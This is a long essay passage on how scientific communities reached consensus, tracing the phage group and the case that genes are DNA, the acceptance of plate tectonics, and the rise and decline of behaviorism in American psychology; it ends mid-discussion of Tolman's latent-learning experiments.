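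In 1945 Delbrück taught the first of 26 annual phage courses at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. More than 400 students attended over the years, including the physicist Leo Szilard. Of some 130 people in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them would surely have done so anyway, since they were already interested in phage when they signed up. Still, attendance at the group's meetings grew from eight people at the first, in 1947, to hundreds at later ones.

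None of this required the group to agree on what genes are made of, and for a while many of its members were wrong about it. They shared an object of study, a set of techniques and the problem of how one phage becomes 200.

### Why biologists expected genes to be protein

Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and in the 1930s nearly everyone who considered the question expected genes to be made of protein. Proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid in varied orders, so there are very many different proteins. DNA has only four kinds of base, called adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine. Under the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which Hermann Steudel proposed and the biochemist Phoebus Levene expanded, DNA was a repetition of one unit containing each base once. If so, DNA might hold a chromosome together, but it could not make one gene different from another.

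Other work seemed to support this view. *A Speculative History of DNA* (Cobb, 2016) cites the crystallographer Dorothy Wrinch, who suggested in 1936 that genes were proteins interwoven in a DNA structure. At about the same time, Wendell Stanley reported that the active component of a virus that infects tobacco plants was a protein. Biologists widely assumed that viruses resembled genes, so they took his report as evidence about genes too. Stanley shared a Nobel Prize in 1946 for the claim, which Cobb calls mistaken.

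Some evidence already pointed to DNA instead. *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery* summarizes studies of liverworts, fungi and maize which found that ultraviolet light caused the most mutations at the wavelengths DNA absorbs best. None of the researchers concluded that genes are DNA. The field's convergence on protein was premature, because it depended on the assumption that DNA was repetitive, and nobody had yet measured the bases well enough to know whether it was.

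### Avery's transforming substance

The challenge came from a hospital laboratory studying pneumonia. Pneumococcus, the bacterium responsible, is dangerous when a sugary capsule hides it from the immune system and harmless when it has no capsule. In 1928 the British researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with a mixture of living bacteria without capsules and dead bacteria with them. Many of the mice died, and Griffith recovered living bacteria from them that had the same type of capsule as the dead bacteria. Something in the dead cells had transformed the living ones, and their descendants kept the new capsule.

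Oswald Avery, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, had built his career on studying the capsule types and at first refused to believe that one could turn into another. After his own laboratory confirmed it, he spent about a decade trying to purify the substance responsible. He published the result with Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty in 1944 (reprinted with an introduction by Rockefeller University, 1994). They took the substance from bacteria with a Type III capsule and tested it on a strain that descended from Type II but had no capsule. That strain had never reverted to Type II on its own, so if it produced a Type III capsule, it must have been transformed.

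To purify the substance they shook the extract with chloroform to remove protein, digested the capsule material with an enzyme, and added alcohol until the active material separated as fibers that wound themselves around the stirring rod. A batch of 75 liters of bacteria yielded 10 to 25 milligrams. The team then tried to identify it in several ways:

- In four preparations, the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus averaged 1.67. The theoretical value for DNA was 1.69, and any substantial amount of protein would have raised the ratio.
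- Enzymes that digest protein had no effect on the activity, and neither did one that digests RNA, a related nucleic acid.
- Of five crude enzyme preparations, the three that broke down known samples of DNA also destroyed the transforming activity. The other two did neither.
- Heating dog serum to 60°C stopped it from breaking down DNA and from destroying the activity. Rabbit serum needed 65°C for complete loss of both effects.

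The purest preparation caused transformation in very small amounts. It worked in all four test tubes at 0.01 micrograms per tube and in two of four at 0.003 micrograms, a concentration of about 1 part in 600 million.

The potency also left room for doubt, because even if only one part in ten thousand of the material was protein, 0.003 micrograms would still contain a few million protein molecules of ordinary size. The three men acknowledged that a trace of some other substance might be responsible. Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at the Rockefeller Institute who had supplied them with DNA for comparison, argued vigorously that protein was responsible.

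Reactions depended on what people could do with the result. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia, redirected his research to DNA, and by 1950 he had shown that the proportions of the bases differ from species to species, which ended the tetranucleotide hypothesis. In France, André Boivin reported similar transformations in *E. coli*, though few accepted them. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbruck* (2016), Delbrück heard the news about eight months before publication and did nothing. "You simply did not know what to do with it," he said later. He was unusually well placed to follow it up, with a skilled group and a virus containing both protein and DNA, but his group treated the virus's multiplication as a problem of counting and logic, and Avery's result was chemical.

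### The blender experiment

Eight years later, a member of the phage group did the experiment that is now in textbooks. A phage's protein contains sulfur while its DNA contains phosphorus, so Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, labeled some T2 phages with radioactive sulfur and others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages infect bacteria, then agitated the bacteria in a kitchen blender to shake off whatever was still attached to the outside. The blender removed 75 percent of the sulfur but only 15 percent of the phosphorus, and the bacteria still produced new phages. These contained less than 1 percent of the sulfur from the original phages and at least 30 percent of the phosphorus.

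Hershey and Chase wrote only that the DNA "has some function", and warned against drawing further chemical conclusions. Their results most readily suggest that the protein is a coat that stays outside while the DNA goes in and directs the production of new viruses. But a quarter of the sulfur stayed with the bacteria, whereas Avery's team had found no demonstrable protein in their purified material. Hershey and Chase had also not determined whether anything else without sulfur went in with the DNA. Cobb considers the experiment too contaminated to show that a virus's genes are DNA, and notes that Hershey argued in 1953 that DNA probably did not determine heredity alone.

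Timing is probably much of the reason people remember the weaker experiment as the decisive one. In 1944 a reader who accepted Avery's chemistry still had to explain how DNA, then thought to be a repetitive molecule, could carry instructions. By 1952 Chargaff had removed that difficulty, and Rollin Hotchkiss had used DNA to transfer a second trait, resistance to penicillin, between pneumococci. Hershey had followed Avery's work closely. In 1950 and 1951 several of his colleagues had wondered whether a phage works like a hypodermic syringe, injecting DNA into the cell, so many of the people whose opinions mattered were half expecting the answer. Cobb thinks data of this quality would not have convinced anyone without Avery's earlier result.

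The audience mattered too. Transformation was an obscure phenomenon in a bacterium that few geneticists had handled, whereas T2 was a virus the phage group already studied. Anyone who had taken the summer course could follow the experiment and see why it was important. The earlier convergence on a shared object of study therefore helped to spread the theory, by supplying a few hundred people already familiar with T2.

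Cobb finds no single moment at which scientists realized that genes are made of DNA. Avery convinced some, Hershey and Chase convinced others, and the double helix convinced others still. Through the 1950s, biologists increasingly treated the idea as a working hypothesis. In a less prominent argument, Daniel Mazia pointed out that the amount of genetic material should be the same in every ordinary cell of a species, double when a cell divides, and be halved in eggs and sperm. No known protein fit this pattern, and Mazia reluctantly accepted DNA. As late as 1961, an article in *Nature* left open the possibility that genes were made of protein.

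### The double helix and the copying of DNA

By early 1953, a biologist could believe that genes are made of DNA without knowing how DNA carries specific instructions or how a cell copies it. James Watson, who had trained with Luria in the phage group, and Francis Crick proposed a structure that addressed both questions. Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins were studying DNA with X-rays in London, and in the same months Franklin independently realized that the order of the bases could provide endless variety.

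In the structure, two chains wind around each other and their bases meet in the middle. Adenine pairs only with thymine, and guanine only with cytosine, which explained why Chargaff had measured equal amounts of the bases in each pair. The bases can come in any order along one chain, so the molecule can carry information. Because each base determines its partner, either chain is enough to rebuild the other. Watson and Crick wrote that the pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material" (quoted in The Scientist's *The Meselson-Stahl Experiment Lives On*). In this mechanism, the two chains separate and each serves as a template for a new partner.

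The double helix is one of the clearest exemplars in science. It solved one problem by showing how a molecule's shape accounts for what it does, and it suggested others of the same kind, such as how the order of bases specifies a protein, which biologists had worked out by 1966. But Cobb doubts that the structure would have been enough by itself. Someone who still thought that genes were protein could have seen the double helix as scaffolding and assumed that its bases simply repeated.

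Delbrück doubted the copying mechanism because two long chains wound around each other are hard to pull apart. In 1954 he suggested that the chains break into short pieces, which are copied and rejoined. Biologists came to distinguish three possibilities. In semi-conservative copying, Watson and Crick's version, each new molecule has one old chain and one new one. In conservative copying, the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one. In dispersive copying, old and new pieces are mixed along every chain.

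Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, found a way to tell them apart by weight. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, until essentially all the DNA was heavy, and then switched them abruptly to ordinary nitrogen. They took samples at intervals, broke open the cells and spun the contents for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute in a solution of cesium chloride. The solution becomes denser toward the outside of the spinning tube, and DNA collects in a band where the density matches its own. Fully heavy and light DNA differ in density by 0.014 grams per cubic centimeter, but their bands are clearly separate.

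| Generations after the switch | Semi-conservative | Conservative | Dispersive, with pieces evenly mixed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All heavy | All heavy | All heavy | All heavy |
| 1 | All half-heavy | Half heavy, half light | All half-heavy | All half-heavy |
| 2 | Half half-heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light | All one-quarter heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |

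After one generation, the DNA formed a single band 50 percent of the way between the light and heavy bands, give or take 2 percent, which ruled out conservative copying. The two bands after the second generation ruled out even mixing. To test Delbrück's scheme more directly, Meselson and Stahl heated the half-heavy DNA. It separated into heavy and light strands, each with about half the original molecular weight. If the chains had broken and rejoined, as Delbrück proposed, each strand would have contained both old and new material. Delbrück submitted the paper to the journal for them.

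Meselson and Stahl noted that their results agreed exactly with the Watson-Crick mechanism but did not prove that the two conserved halves were single chains. Oddly, heating DNA from salmon sperm made it collapse without halving its weight. One possible explanation was that bacterial DNA is more complex than salmon DNA, which would have been a problem for the double helix. Biologists accepted semi-conservative copying despite this anomaly. By then most of them probably needed little persuading that genes are DNA, so the experiment strengthened that convergence rather than starting it.

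### Who founded molecular biology

In the best-known account, Delbrück's group founded molecular biology. His colleagues published a volume of recollections, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, for his sixtieth birthday in 1966. In 1972 the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the group as a case study in how a specialty grows. According to the National Academies Press memoir, which draws on his work, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology until 1953. Some of the physicists had probably read *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book in which Erwin Schrödinger publicized Delbrück's early ideas about the gene.

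The historian Pnina Abir-Am criticized such accounts in a 1982 essay review, *How Scientists View Their Heroes*, whose subtitle refers to "myth construction". When participants write the history of their field, they tend to put their own group at the center. The Caltech magazine's article, for example, draws a "fairly direct line" from Ellis and Delbrück through Luria and Hershey to Watson and Crick, a line that leaves out Avery, Chargaff and everyone who took an X-ray photograph of DNA. *Deep Reads*, Chisholm's (2014) guide to books on the subject, includes the Paris and Cambridge laboratories alongside the phage group. It also recommends Soraya de Chadarevian's history of the Cambridge work, which covers technicians, administrators and Britain's postwar reconstruction. Abir-Am's criticism seems right about the theory that genes are DNA, but the phage group has a much stronger claim to a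 central role in the growth of a community of researchers, which was Mullins's subject.

Funding may also have been the trigger. The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, paid for the fellowships that took Delbrück to Bohr in 1931 and to Caltech in 1937. It then paid half his salary at Vanderbilt University in Nashville on condition that half his time was free for biology. Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences program, used the phrase "molecular biology" in the Foundation's report for 1938. Without the Foundation's support, Delbrück might well have stayed a physicist. But it sent him to California to study flies, and he switched to phage because he had missed a seminar. Avery's money came from the Rockefeller Institute, a separate body with the same benefactor, which had hired him in 1913 to work on pneumonia. So the funding gave researchers time and freedom, but they found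 the productive problems themselves. Abir-Am has also questioned how much credit the Foundation's policy deserves.

Delbrück never found the paradox he had hoped phage would reveal, because ordinary chemistry explained how genes are copied, but the phage experiments were still valid. In the early 1950s he moved on to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends toward light, which he expected to do for the study of the senses what phage had done for genetics. From 1965 he ran eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, with more than 100 participants in total. He had the same summer laboratory and far more prestige than in 1945, but the researchers did not find out exactly how the fungus turns light into growth, and *Phycomyces* never became the standard organism for its field.

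## Continental drift and plate tectonics, 1912 to 1968

Earth scientists, unlike early geneticists, had an established view to give up. They had long agreed that continents stay where they formed, a view historians call fixism. Most of them abandoned it between 1966 and 1968 for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move a few centimeters a year and carry the continents with them. By then the idea that continents move was half a century old, and most American geologists had dismissed it for much of that time.

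### Wegener's case for drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangea, and had since drifted apart. Iseda's *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* divides Wegener's evidence into geology, fossils and climate. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and a sequence of sedimentary rocks in South Africa closely matches one in Brazil. The two continents share many early fossil plants and animals but far fewer from later periods, after the Atlantic would have opened between them.

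The climate evidence was perhaps the most striking. About 280 million years ago, ice sheets left debris in South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia. If those lands had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached India while northern lands were tropical. If the southern continents lay together near the pole, a single polar ice cap could account for all the debris. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes how Wegener and Vladimir Köppen plotted ancient deserts, jungles and ice sheets on maps of the reassembled continents and got a simple, plausible picture of past climates.

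Many geologists explained the shared fossils by supposing that land had once connected the continents and later sunk. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that parts of its crust had collapsed to form ocean basins. But gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, a principle called isostasy, so a continent could not sink and become ocean floor. Wegener concluded that the continents must have moved sideways.

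He was much less convincing about how the continents moved. He pictured them plowing through the ocean floor, driven by tides and by a force that pushes them away from the poles, but critics showed that these forces were far too small. *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (Le Pichon, 2013) recounts another objection, from the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who argued that the sea floor has hills and hollows as large as those on land, so it must be strong enough to support them and too strong for a continent to push through.

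### Why American geologists rejected drift

Supporters of drift proposed several mechanisms for it, and geologists debated them at length. For this reason, the historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls it false that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what moved the continents, which is the usual explanation. Reginald Daly at Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, in Ireland, thought that heat from radioactive rocks melts the layer beneath the continents from time to time and frees them to move.

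The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view. He argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer below the crust, which rise under ocean ridges, sink under trenches and drag the continents along. Earthquake waves showed that the mantle is solid, but Holmes replied that rock can be rigid under quick shaking and still flow under sustained pressure. Many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift, but American opposition did not weaken.

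Oreskes attributes the opposition to three commitments that American geologists had made before the debate began. One was to the "method of multiple working hypotheses", which required researchers to weigh observations against several possible explanations. To these geologists, Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. Americans also associated good science with democracy, and his sweeping theory looked autocratic to them.

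Geologists were also committed to a particular version of isostasy. John Pratt had proposed that mountains float because their rock is less dense, and George Airy that they float because the crust beneath them is thicker. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted Pratt's version. The accuracy of the predictions was good evidence for isostasy but much weaker evidence for Pratt's version, yet geologists came to treat it as good evidence for both.

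The last commitment was to interpreting the past by the present. Geologists routinely inferred ancient climates from fossil animals. If the continents and oceans had once been arranged differently, a tropical continent might not have had tropical animals, and such inferences would be unreliable.

In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later subsided. The only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but American geologists widely accepted them, and debate over continental drift lapsed in the United States for two decades.

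Oreskes's explanation has a clear advantage because Europeans knew the same proposed mechanisms but were more receptive to drift. The philosopher Rachel Laudan, whose work Iseda reviews, adds that geologists had accepted isostasy because the evidence for it was overwhelming, even though it also conflicted with the belief in a solid Earth. They later accepted plate tectonics without knowing what force moves the plates. So the lack of a mechanism made drift harder to believe, but stronger evidence could have persuaded geologists anyway.

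### New evidence from magnetism and the sea floor

Better evidence began to arrive in the 1950s. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, so old rocks record where the magnetic pole lay. Keith Runcorn's group in Britain traced the pole's apparent path using European rocks and then American ones. The two paths differed by a consistent amount, and the difference disappeared if Europe and North America had once been joined. Runcorn had expected to show that only the pole had moved, but he came to support drift. According to Le Pichon, almost all British earth scientists supported drift by 1964, but most Americans did not. The method was unfamiliar to most geologists, and it gave a rock's original latitude but not its longitude.

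Meanwhile the US Navy was paying for a survey of the ocean floor. Researchers from the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York found that a rift valley runs along the crest of the mid-ocean ridges, a mountain chain about 60,000 kilometers long. The sediment on the sea floor was far too thin for a floor as old as the continents. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton explained both findings with what became known as sea-floor spreading. He proposed that mantle rock rises at the ridges, forms new sea floor, moves outward and sinks again at the trenches. The continents ride along passively instead of plowing through the sea floor.

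### The magnetic stripe prediction

Sea-floor spreading became testable in 1963, when Lawrence Morley in Canada and Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge independently combined it with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses direction. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. Molten rock solidifies at the ridge and records the direction of the field at that time.
2. The new sea floor splits and moves away on both sides, and more rock fills the gap.
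3. When the field reverses, rock at the ridge begins to record the opposite direction.
4. The sea floor therefore carries stripes of alternating magnetization parallel to the ridge, and the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other.
5. If spreading is steady, the widths of the stripes should be proportional to the times between reversals, which geologists can measure separately by dating lava on land.

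The initial evidence was thin. In *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, Vine and Matthews (1963) relied mainly on a survey of an area 50 by 40 nautical miles in the Indian Ocean. They examined two volcano-like features there and calculated that one was magnetized in reverse. Across the ridge, a model with uniform magnetization matched the measurements poorly, so they proposed blocks about 20 kilometers wide, magnetized in alternating directions. They acknowledged that differences in the strength of magnetization could explain the pattern without any reversals.

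Two journals rejected Morley's paper as too speculative, according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Le Pichon, who was at Lamont, read the Cambridge paper when it appeared and remembers no serious discussion of it. Nobody followed up either paper for two years. Vine conceded in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (1966) that the idea had at first raised more problems than it solved. The clearest stripes, in the northeast Pacific, seemed to belong to no ridge, and at the known ridges only the central stripe was clear.

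In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson identified a ridge among the Pacific stripes, the Juan de Fuca Ridge, with fairly symmetrical stripes around it. But the stripes matched the reversal dates established on land only if the rate of spreading had varied erratically. Those dates turned out to be missing a brief episode, the Jaramillo event, in which the field had pointed the way it does now. Researchers studying lava on land and others studying sediment cores then found it independently. Including it made the calculated spreading rate much steadier. Vine noted ruefully that with more faith in steady spreading, he and Wilson could have predicted the event.

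### The tests of 1966 to 1968

The result that changed most minds came from the research ship Eltanin. In April 1966, Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Lamont presented a magnetic profile from the ship's nineteenth cruise, known as Eltanin-19, at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union. The profile ran about 1,000 kilometers across a ridge in the South Pacific, and its two halves were almost perfect mirror images. The stripes also matched the reversal dates. Lava on land, sediment cores and the sea floor all gave the same sequence of reversals, and fixists had no explanation for the agreement.

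Once a stripe has a date, its distance from the ridge gives the speed of the sea floor:

spreading rate on one side = distance from the ridge ÷ age.

At the Reykjanes Ridge, southwest of Iceland, Vine closely matched the measured stripes with a model in which the central stripe ends 7 kilometers from the ridge. Rock at that edge formed during the last reversal, about 700,000 years ago, so the ocean floor has spread at about 1 centimeter a year on each side, and the two sides separate at 2 centimeters a year. The fit suggested that the true rate was slightly lower. Vine could check this rate over a much longer period. The ocean floor there extends about 600 kilometers on each side of the ridge, and volcanic rocks in Britain that probably date from the opening of that part of the Atlantic are about 60 million years old, which again gives 1 centimeter a year on each side. In the South Pacific,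 where Vine estimated a rate of 4.4 centimeters a year on each side, rock from the last reversal lies about 31 kilometers from the ridge.

A second test used earthquakes and did not depend on magnetism. In many places a fault cuts across a ridge and the two ends do not line up. Suppose the ridge runs north to south and its southern part lies farther east. If a fault had torn apart a continuous ridge, the ground south of the fault would be moving east relative to the ground north of it. Wilson realized that spreading implies the opposite. Between the two ends, the ground north of the fault moves east, away from the northern part of the ridge, while the ground south of it moves west, away from the southern part. He called such a fault a transform fault. Lynn Sykes of Lamont worked out the direction of slip from earthquake records and reported in November 1966 that it matched Wilson's prediction.

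Jason Morgan at Princeton, and Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, then described the motion of the whole surface by treating it as a set of rigid plates. Euler had proved that any movement of a rigid piece over a sphere is a rotation around a fixed axis, so a few measurements at a ridge determine how the entire plate moves. Le Pichon used spreading at the ridges to calculate how fast six plates should converge at the trenches, and the results agreed well with the pattern of earthquakes there. In 1968 Bryan Isacks, Jack Oliver and Sykes used Le Pichon's model to show that plate tectonics was compatible with earthquakes worldwide. Le Pichon says their paper had a major effect on geologists because it showed the theory's predictive power.

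### Who changed their minds

Le Pichon changed his mind quickly. In April 1966 he defended a thesis that rejected sea-floor spreading. In May Pitman showed him Eltanin-19, and he went home and told his wife, "Hess is right." At a conference in New York that November, the chairman, Edward Bullard, could not find anyone willing to defend fixism.

The people in that room knew the ocean data well, but other geologists took longer to accept the theory. *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, a reprint of an April 1967 Science News item, describes a community split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof. Maurice Ewing, Lamont's director, never accepted the theory. Shortly before his death in 1974, he told Le Pichon that each time his ship returned he hoped for evidence against it. Vladimir Beloussov led a strong opposition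 in the Soviet Union.

Although these stories seem to support Planck's remark about old scientists and new truths, older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, according to Hektoen International's summary of the evidence. Peter Messeri studied the question systematically in 1988, taking account of differences in research interests and professional standing. Perhaps established scientists had less to lose by backing the theory. Hess and Wilson, for example, were around sixty, and Wilson had defended fixism until shortly before his conversion in 1963. Le Pichon, however, recalls that the people who developed and tested the theory were mostly about thirty, and that many older scientists fought it for as long as they reasonably could.

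A geologist's specialty probably mattered more. Le Pichon thinks that after 1966, conversion depended on how close a person's field was to oceanography and geophysics. Milsom, who criticizes Oreskes for neglecting this point, observes that few geologists worked at sea in the years after the war and that continental rocks are much more complicated than those of the ocean floor.

The timing suggests that the confirmed predictions of 1966 triggered agreement in the United States. Navy money had been available since the war, and Holmes's mechanism since the late 1920s, but neither had produced agreement. In Britain, the magnetism of rocks on land had already persuaded most researchers of continental drift.

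### Were the skeptics unreasonable?

American geologists arguably rejected continental drift without good enough reason. *American Intransigence* (2007) examines the 1926 symposium that many historians credit with turning them against Wegener, and argues that its papers did not justify rejecting every form of drift. Later work has largely confirmed the evidence that Wegener and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit assembled. Many American geologists also accepted land bridges on weaker evidence than they demanded for drift.

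The other answer is that the early evidence was poor. In a 1988 paper that Iseda discusses, Oreskes herself pointed out that Wegener relied on similarities between rocks or fossils, which depend heavily on the observer's judgment, whereas the evidence of the 1960s consisted of measurements. McKenzie has argued that the plates' rigidity is obvious only in the oceans, because continental rocks deform in much more complicated ways, so nobody could have seen it in the 1920s.

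Accurate measurements could still mislead researchers. In 1965 Le Pichon and Marcus Langseth calculated how much heat should escape from the sea floor if Hess's theory of sea-floor spreading was right. Their answer was three times the measured amount, so they rejected the theory. They had made no error in the calculation or the measurements, but seawater circulating through the crust carries away much of the heat, and their instruments could not detect this loss. McKenzie, who already believed in spreading, did the same calculation a year later and made it fit the measurements by assuming an unrealistically cool mantle.

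Geologists accepted plate tectonics before anyone had resolved this anomaly or explained why the sediment in some trenches lay undisturbed when the sea floor was supposedly sliding beneath it. Between 1968 and 1975, drilling confirmed the predicted ages of the sea floor, and satellites first measured the plates' motion in the 1980s. Geologists' agreement went somewhat beyond the evidence, but by 1968 the theory had passed several independent tests that it could easily have failed.

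Geologists in the 1920s could reasonably doubt Wegener's theory, but abandoning the subject was hard to justify. The method of multiple working hypotheses should have led American geologists to keep drift among the possibilities, but few took it up when Daly urged them to. As late as the early 1960s, senior geophysicists at American meetings attacked the few who defended it. Wilson followed the method more faithfully. Around 1960 he was working on three incompatible theories at once, in which the Earth was shrinking, expanding or churning with convection currents. The convection theory led him to the basic idea of plates.

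## Behaviorism in American psychology, 1913 to 1990

Behaviorism declined in American psychology, unlike plate tectonics, which earth scientists have kept since 1968. Behaviorists held that psychology should be a science of behavior rather than of the mind. Their share of the field's citations grew for several decades, peaked around 1960 and fell steeply after 1975. Citation studies suggest that behaviorists never had a majority, and that behaviorism and cognitive psychology, the study of memory, attention and other mental processes, grew side by side for about a decade before behaviorism declined. In the more familiar account, behaviorists dominated American psychology until a "cognitive revolution" replaced them with cognitive psychologists.

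### What behaviorists proposed

At the start of the twentieth century, most psychologists studied consciousness, mainly through introspection, in which trained observers report on their own experience. John B. Watson, who studied animals at Johns Hopkins University, wanted psychology to abandon both. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), he called psychology "a purely objective experimental branch of natural science" and said its goal was to predict and control behavior.

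Watson's strongest argument was that introspection had produced disputes no experiment could settle. Some psychologists said that a visual sensation has four attributes (quality, extension, duration and intensity), while others added clearness or order. They also disagreed about what a feeling is and whether there are four color sensations or a very large number. A chemist who fails to repeat a result suspects the apparatus or impure materials and can settle the matter with better technique, but a psychologist who failed to repeat an introspective result was told that his introspection was poor. Better equipment could not show which observer was right, because nobody else can observe the experience in question. Edward Titchener, the leading American defender of introspection, considered such disagreements natural in a young science. Watson expected psychologists to be having the same arguments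 in two hundred years unless they gave up introspection.

Colleagues also kept asking Watson what his animal experiments had to do with human consciousness. He resented the question and had no good answer to it. He proposed to study people and animals in the same way, by finding out which stimuli produce which responses until he could predict the response from the stimulus and vice versa.

Later behaviorists explained most learning by conditioning. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, an animal learns to respond to a signal that regularly comes before something important, such as food. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats an action because a reward has followed it, an effect behaviorists called reinforcement.

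They disagreed about what a theory of conditioning should look like. Clark Hull, at Yale, wrote his as a set of postulates and equations. In his 1943 version,

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive.

In Clark Hull's theory, each rewarded trial strengthens a habit by a fixed fraction of the gap between its current strength and a maximum. Drive comes from a need such as hunger. The theory multiplies habit strength by drive, so even a well-trained rat should not run a maze if it has no drive. B. F. Skinner distrusted such theories. He put a rat or pigeon in a box with a lever or key that delivered food, and recorded how the rate of pressing or pecking depended on when the food came. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, would speak of a rat's purposes and expectations as long as he could define them by its behavior. Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, call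 these three approaches deductive, inductive and purposive.

All three men shared a rule about evidence. *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) defines methodological behaviorism as the doctrine that psychology must rest on publicly observable data. The rule leaves open whether minds exist and how learning works. Skinner's radical behaviorism made the stronger claim that thoughts and feelings are private events that obey the same principles as pressing a lever. A psychologist could therefore reject Skinner's explanations, or Hull's, and still follow the rule.

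### How dominant behaviorists were

Watson's article attracted little attention until the early 1920s. Braat and colleagues applied co-citation analysis to 119,278 articles published between 1920 and 1970, mapping the roughly 200 most-cited authors of each decade. Behaviorist clusters drew 19 percent of the citations in the 1920s, 30 percent in the 1930s, and 27 or 28 percent in each of the next three decades. Mental testers, who measured intelligence and personality, formed a larger cluster in every decade. These figures overstate the behaviorists' share, because in some decades their cluster included opponents such as the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive whole patterns. The most-cited author of the 1960s was still Sigmund Freud, with almost four times as many citations as Kenneth Spence, the leading behaviorist.

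The table gives the percentage of citations that went to each approach on the maps that Engelen and colleagues made for 1946 to 1990.

| Period | Behaviorist clusters | Cognitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21 | None |
| 1951–55 | 18–31 | None |
| 1956–60 | 15–37 | None |
| 1961–65 | 20–38 | 13–18 |
| 1966–70 | 20–23 | 13–28 |
| 1971–75 | 19–25 | 16–26 |
| 1976–80 | 11–21 | 21–26 |
| 1981–85 | 7–11 | 21–29 |
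| 1986–90 | 5–9 | 23–33 |

The figures are ranges because each period has several maps covering different numbers of authors. In 1946–50 behaviorists drew 21 percent of the citations among the top 200 authors but only 14 percent among the top 800. Behaviorism evidently had some very prominent leaders but few ordinary practitioners. Some authors also change clusters from map to map. William Estes, who did both behaviorist and cognitive work, is in the behaviorist cluster on the smaller maps for 1971–75 and in the cognitive cluster on the larger ones.

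The figure of 38 percent for 1961–65 is misleadingly high because it comes from the map of the top 200 authors, where the behaviorist cluster includes several founders of cognitive psychology, among them George Miller and Jerome Bruner. On the larger maps, these founders form a separate cluster, and the behaviorists' share drops to 20 to 22 percent. On the top-200 map for 1986–90, the software instead placed Skinner and the few other remaining behaviorists among the cognitive psychologists, leaving no behaviorist cluster. The range of 5 to 9 percent excludes that map's share of zero.

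These numbers seem hard to reconcile with what participants remember. In *Looking back*, a debate between Hobbs and Burman (2009), Jeremy Burman quotes Miller's recollection that behaviorists owned everything in psychology, including the honors, the textbooks and the money. But Miller was an experimental psychologist, and most of the authors who outnumbered the behaviorists were not. Braat and colleagues' map for the 1950s has one cluster of behaviorists, with 18,696 citations, and another of Gestalt psychologists and other experimenters, with 7,848, so behaviorists drew about 70 percent of the citations in those two clusters. A young experimenter could reasonably have felt that behaviorists ran the field, even though a psychologist who designed intelligence tests could mostly ignore them.

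Citations may also understate how much behaviorists influenced their colleagues. Among the 100 most common terms in article titles, the cluster containing behaviorist vocabulary grew from 9 terms in the 1920s to 23 in the 1950s. Some of these, such as "effect", are too general to prove much, but others, such as "reinforcement" and "extinction", came from conditioning experiments.

### Results that conditioning theory did not predict

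Many conditioning researchers hoped to find laws of learning that would apply to any animal, action or signal. Gregory Kimble, quoted in a Macmillan textbook, wrote in 1956 that almost any action an organism can perform can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive. Several experiments gave evidence against such laws, and a behaviorist ran the earliest of them.

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11, and on day 12 made about as few errors as the first group. If rewards build habits a little at a time, one reward should not have been enough to cause such a large improvement. The rats had apparently learned the maze without reward, and used what they knew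 once there was a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Hull's followers could answer that being taken out of the maze might itself be a small reward, and that the size of a reward might affect how hard a rat tries rather than how much it has learned. Tolman argued instead that rats form something like a map of the maze. Many philosophers and psychologists have treated his 1948 article on these "cognitive maps" as his farewell to behaviorism. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that this interpretation badly distorts the article by reading it in light of later psychology. Latent learning did count against the idea that all learning requires reward, but Tolman's evidence for it was purely behavioral.

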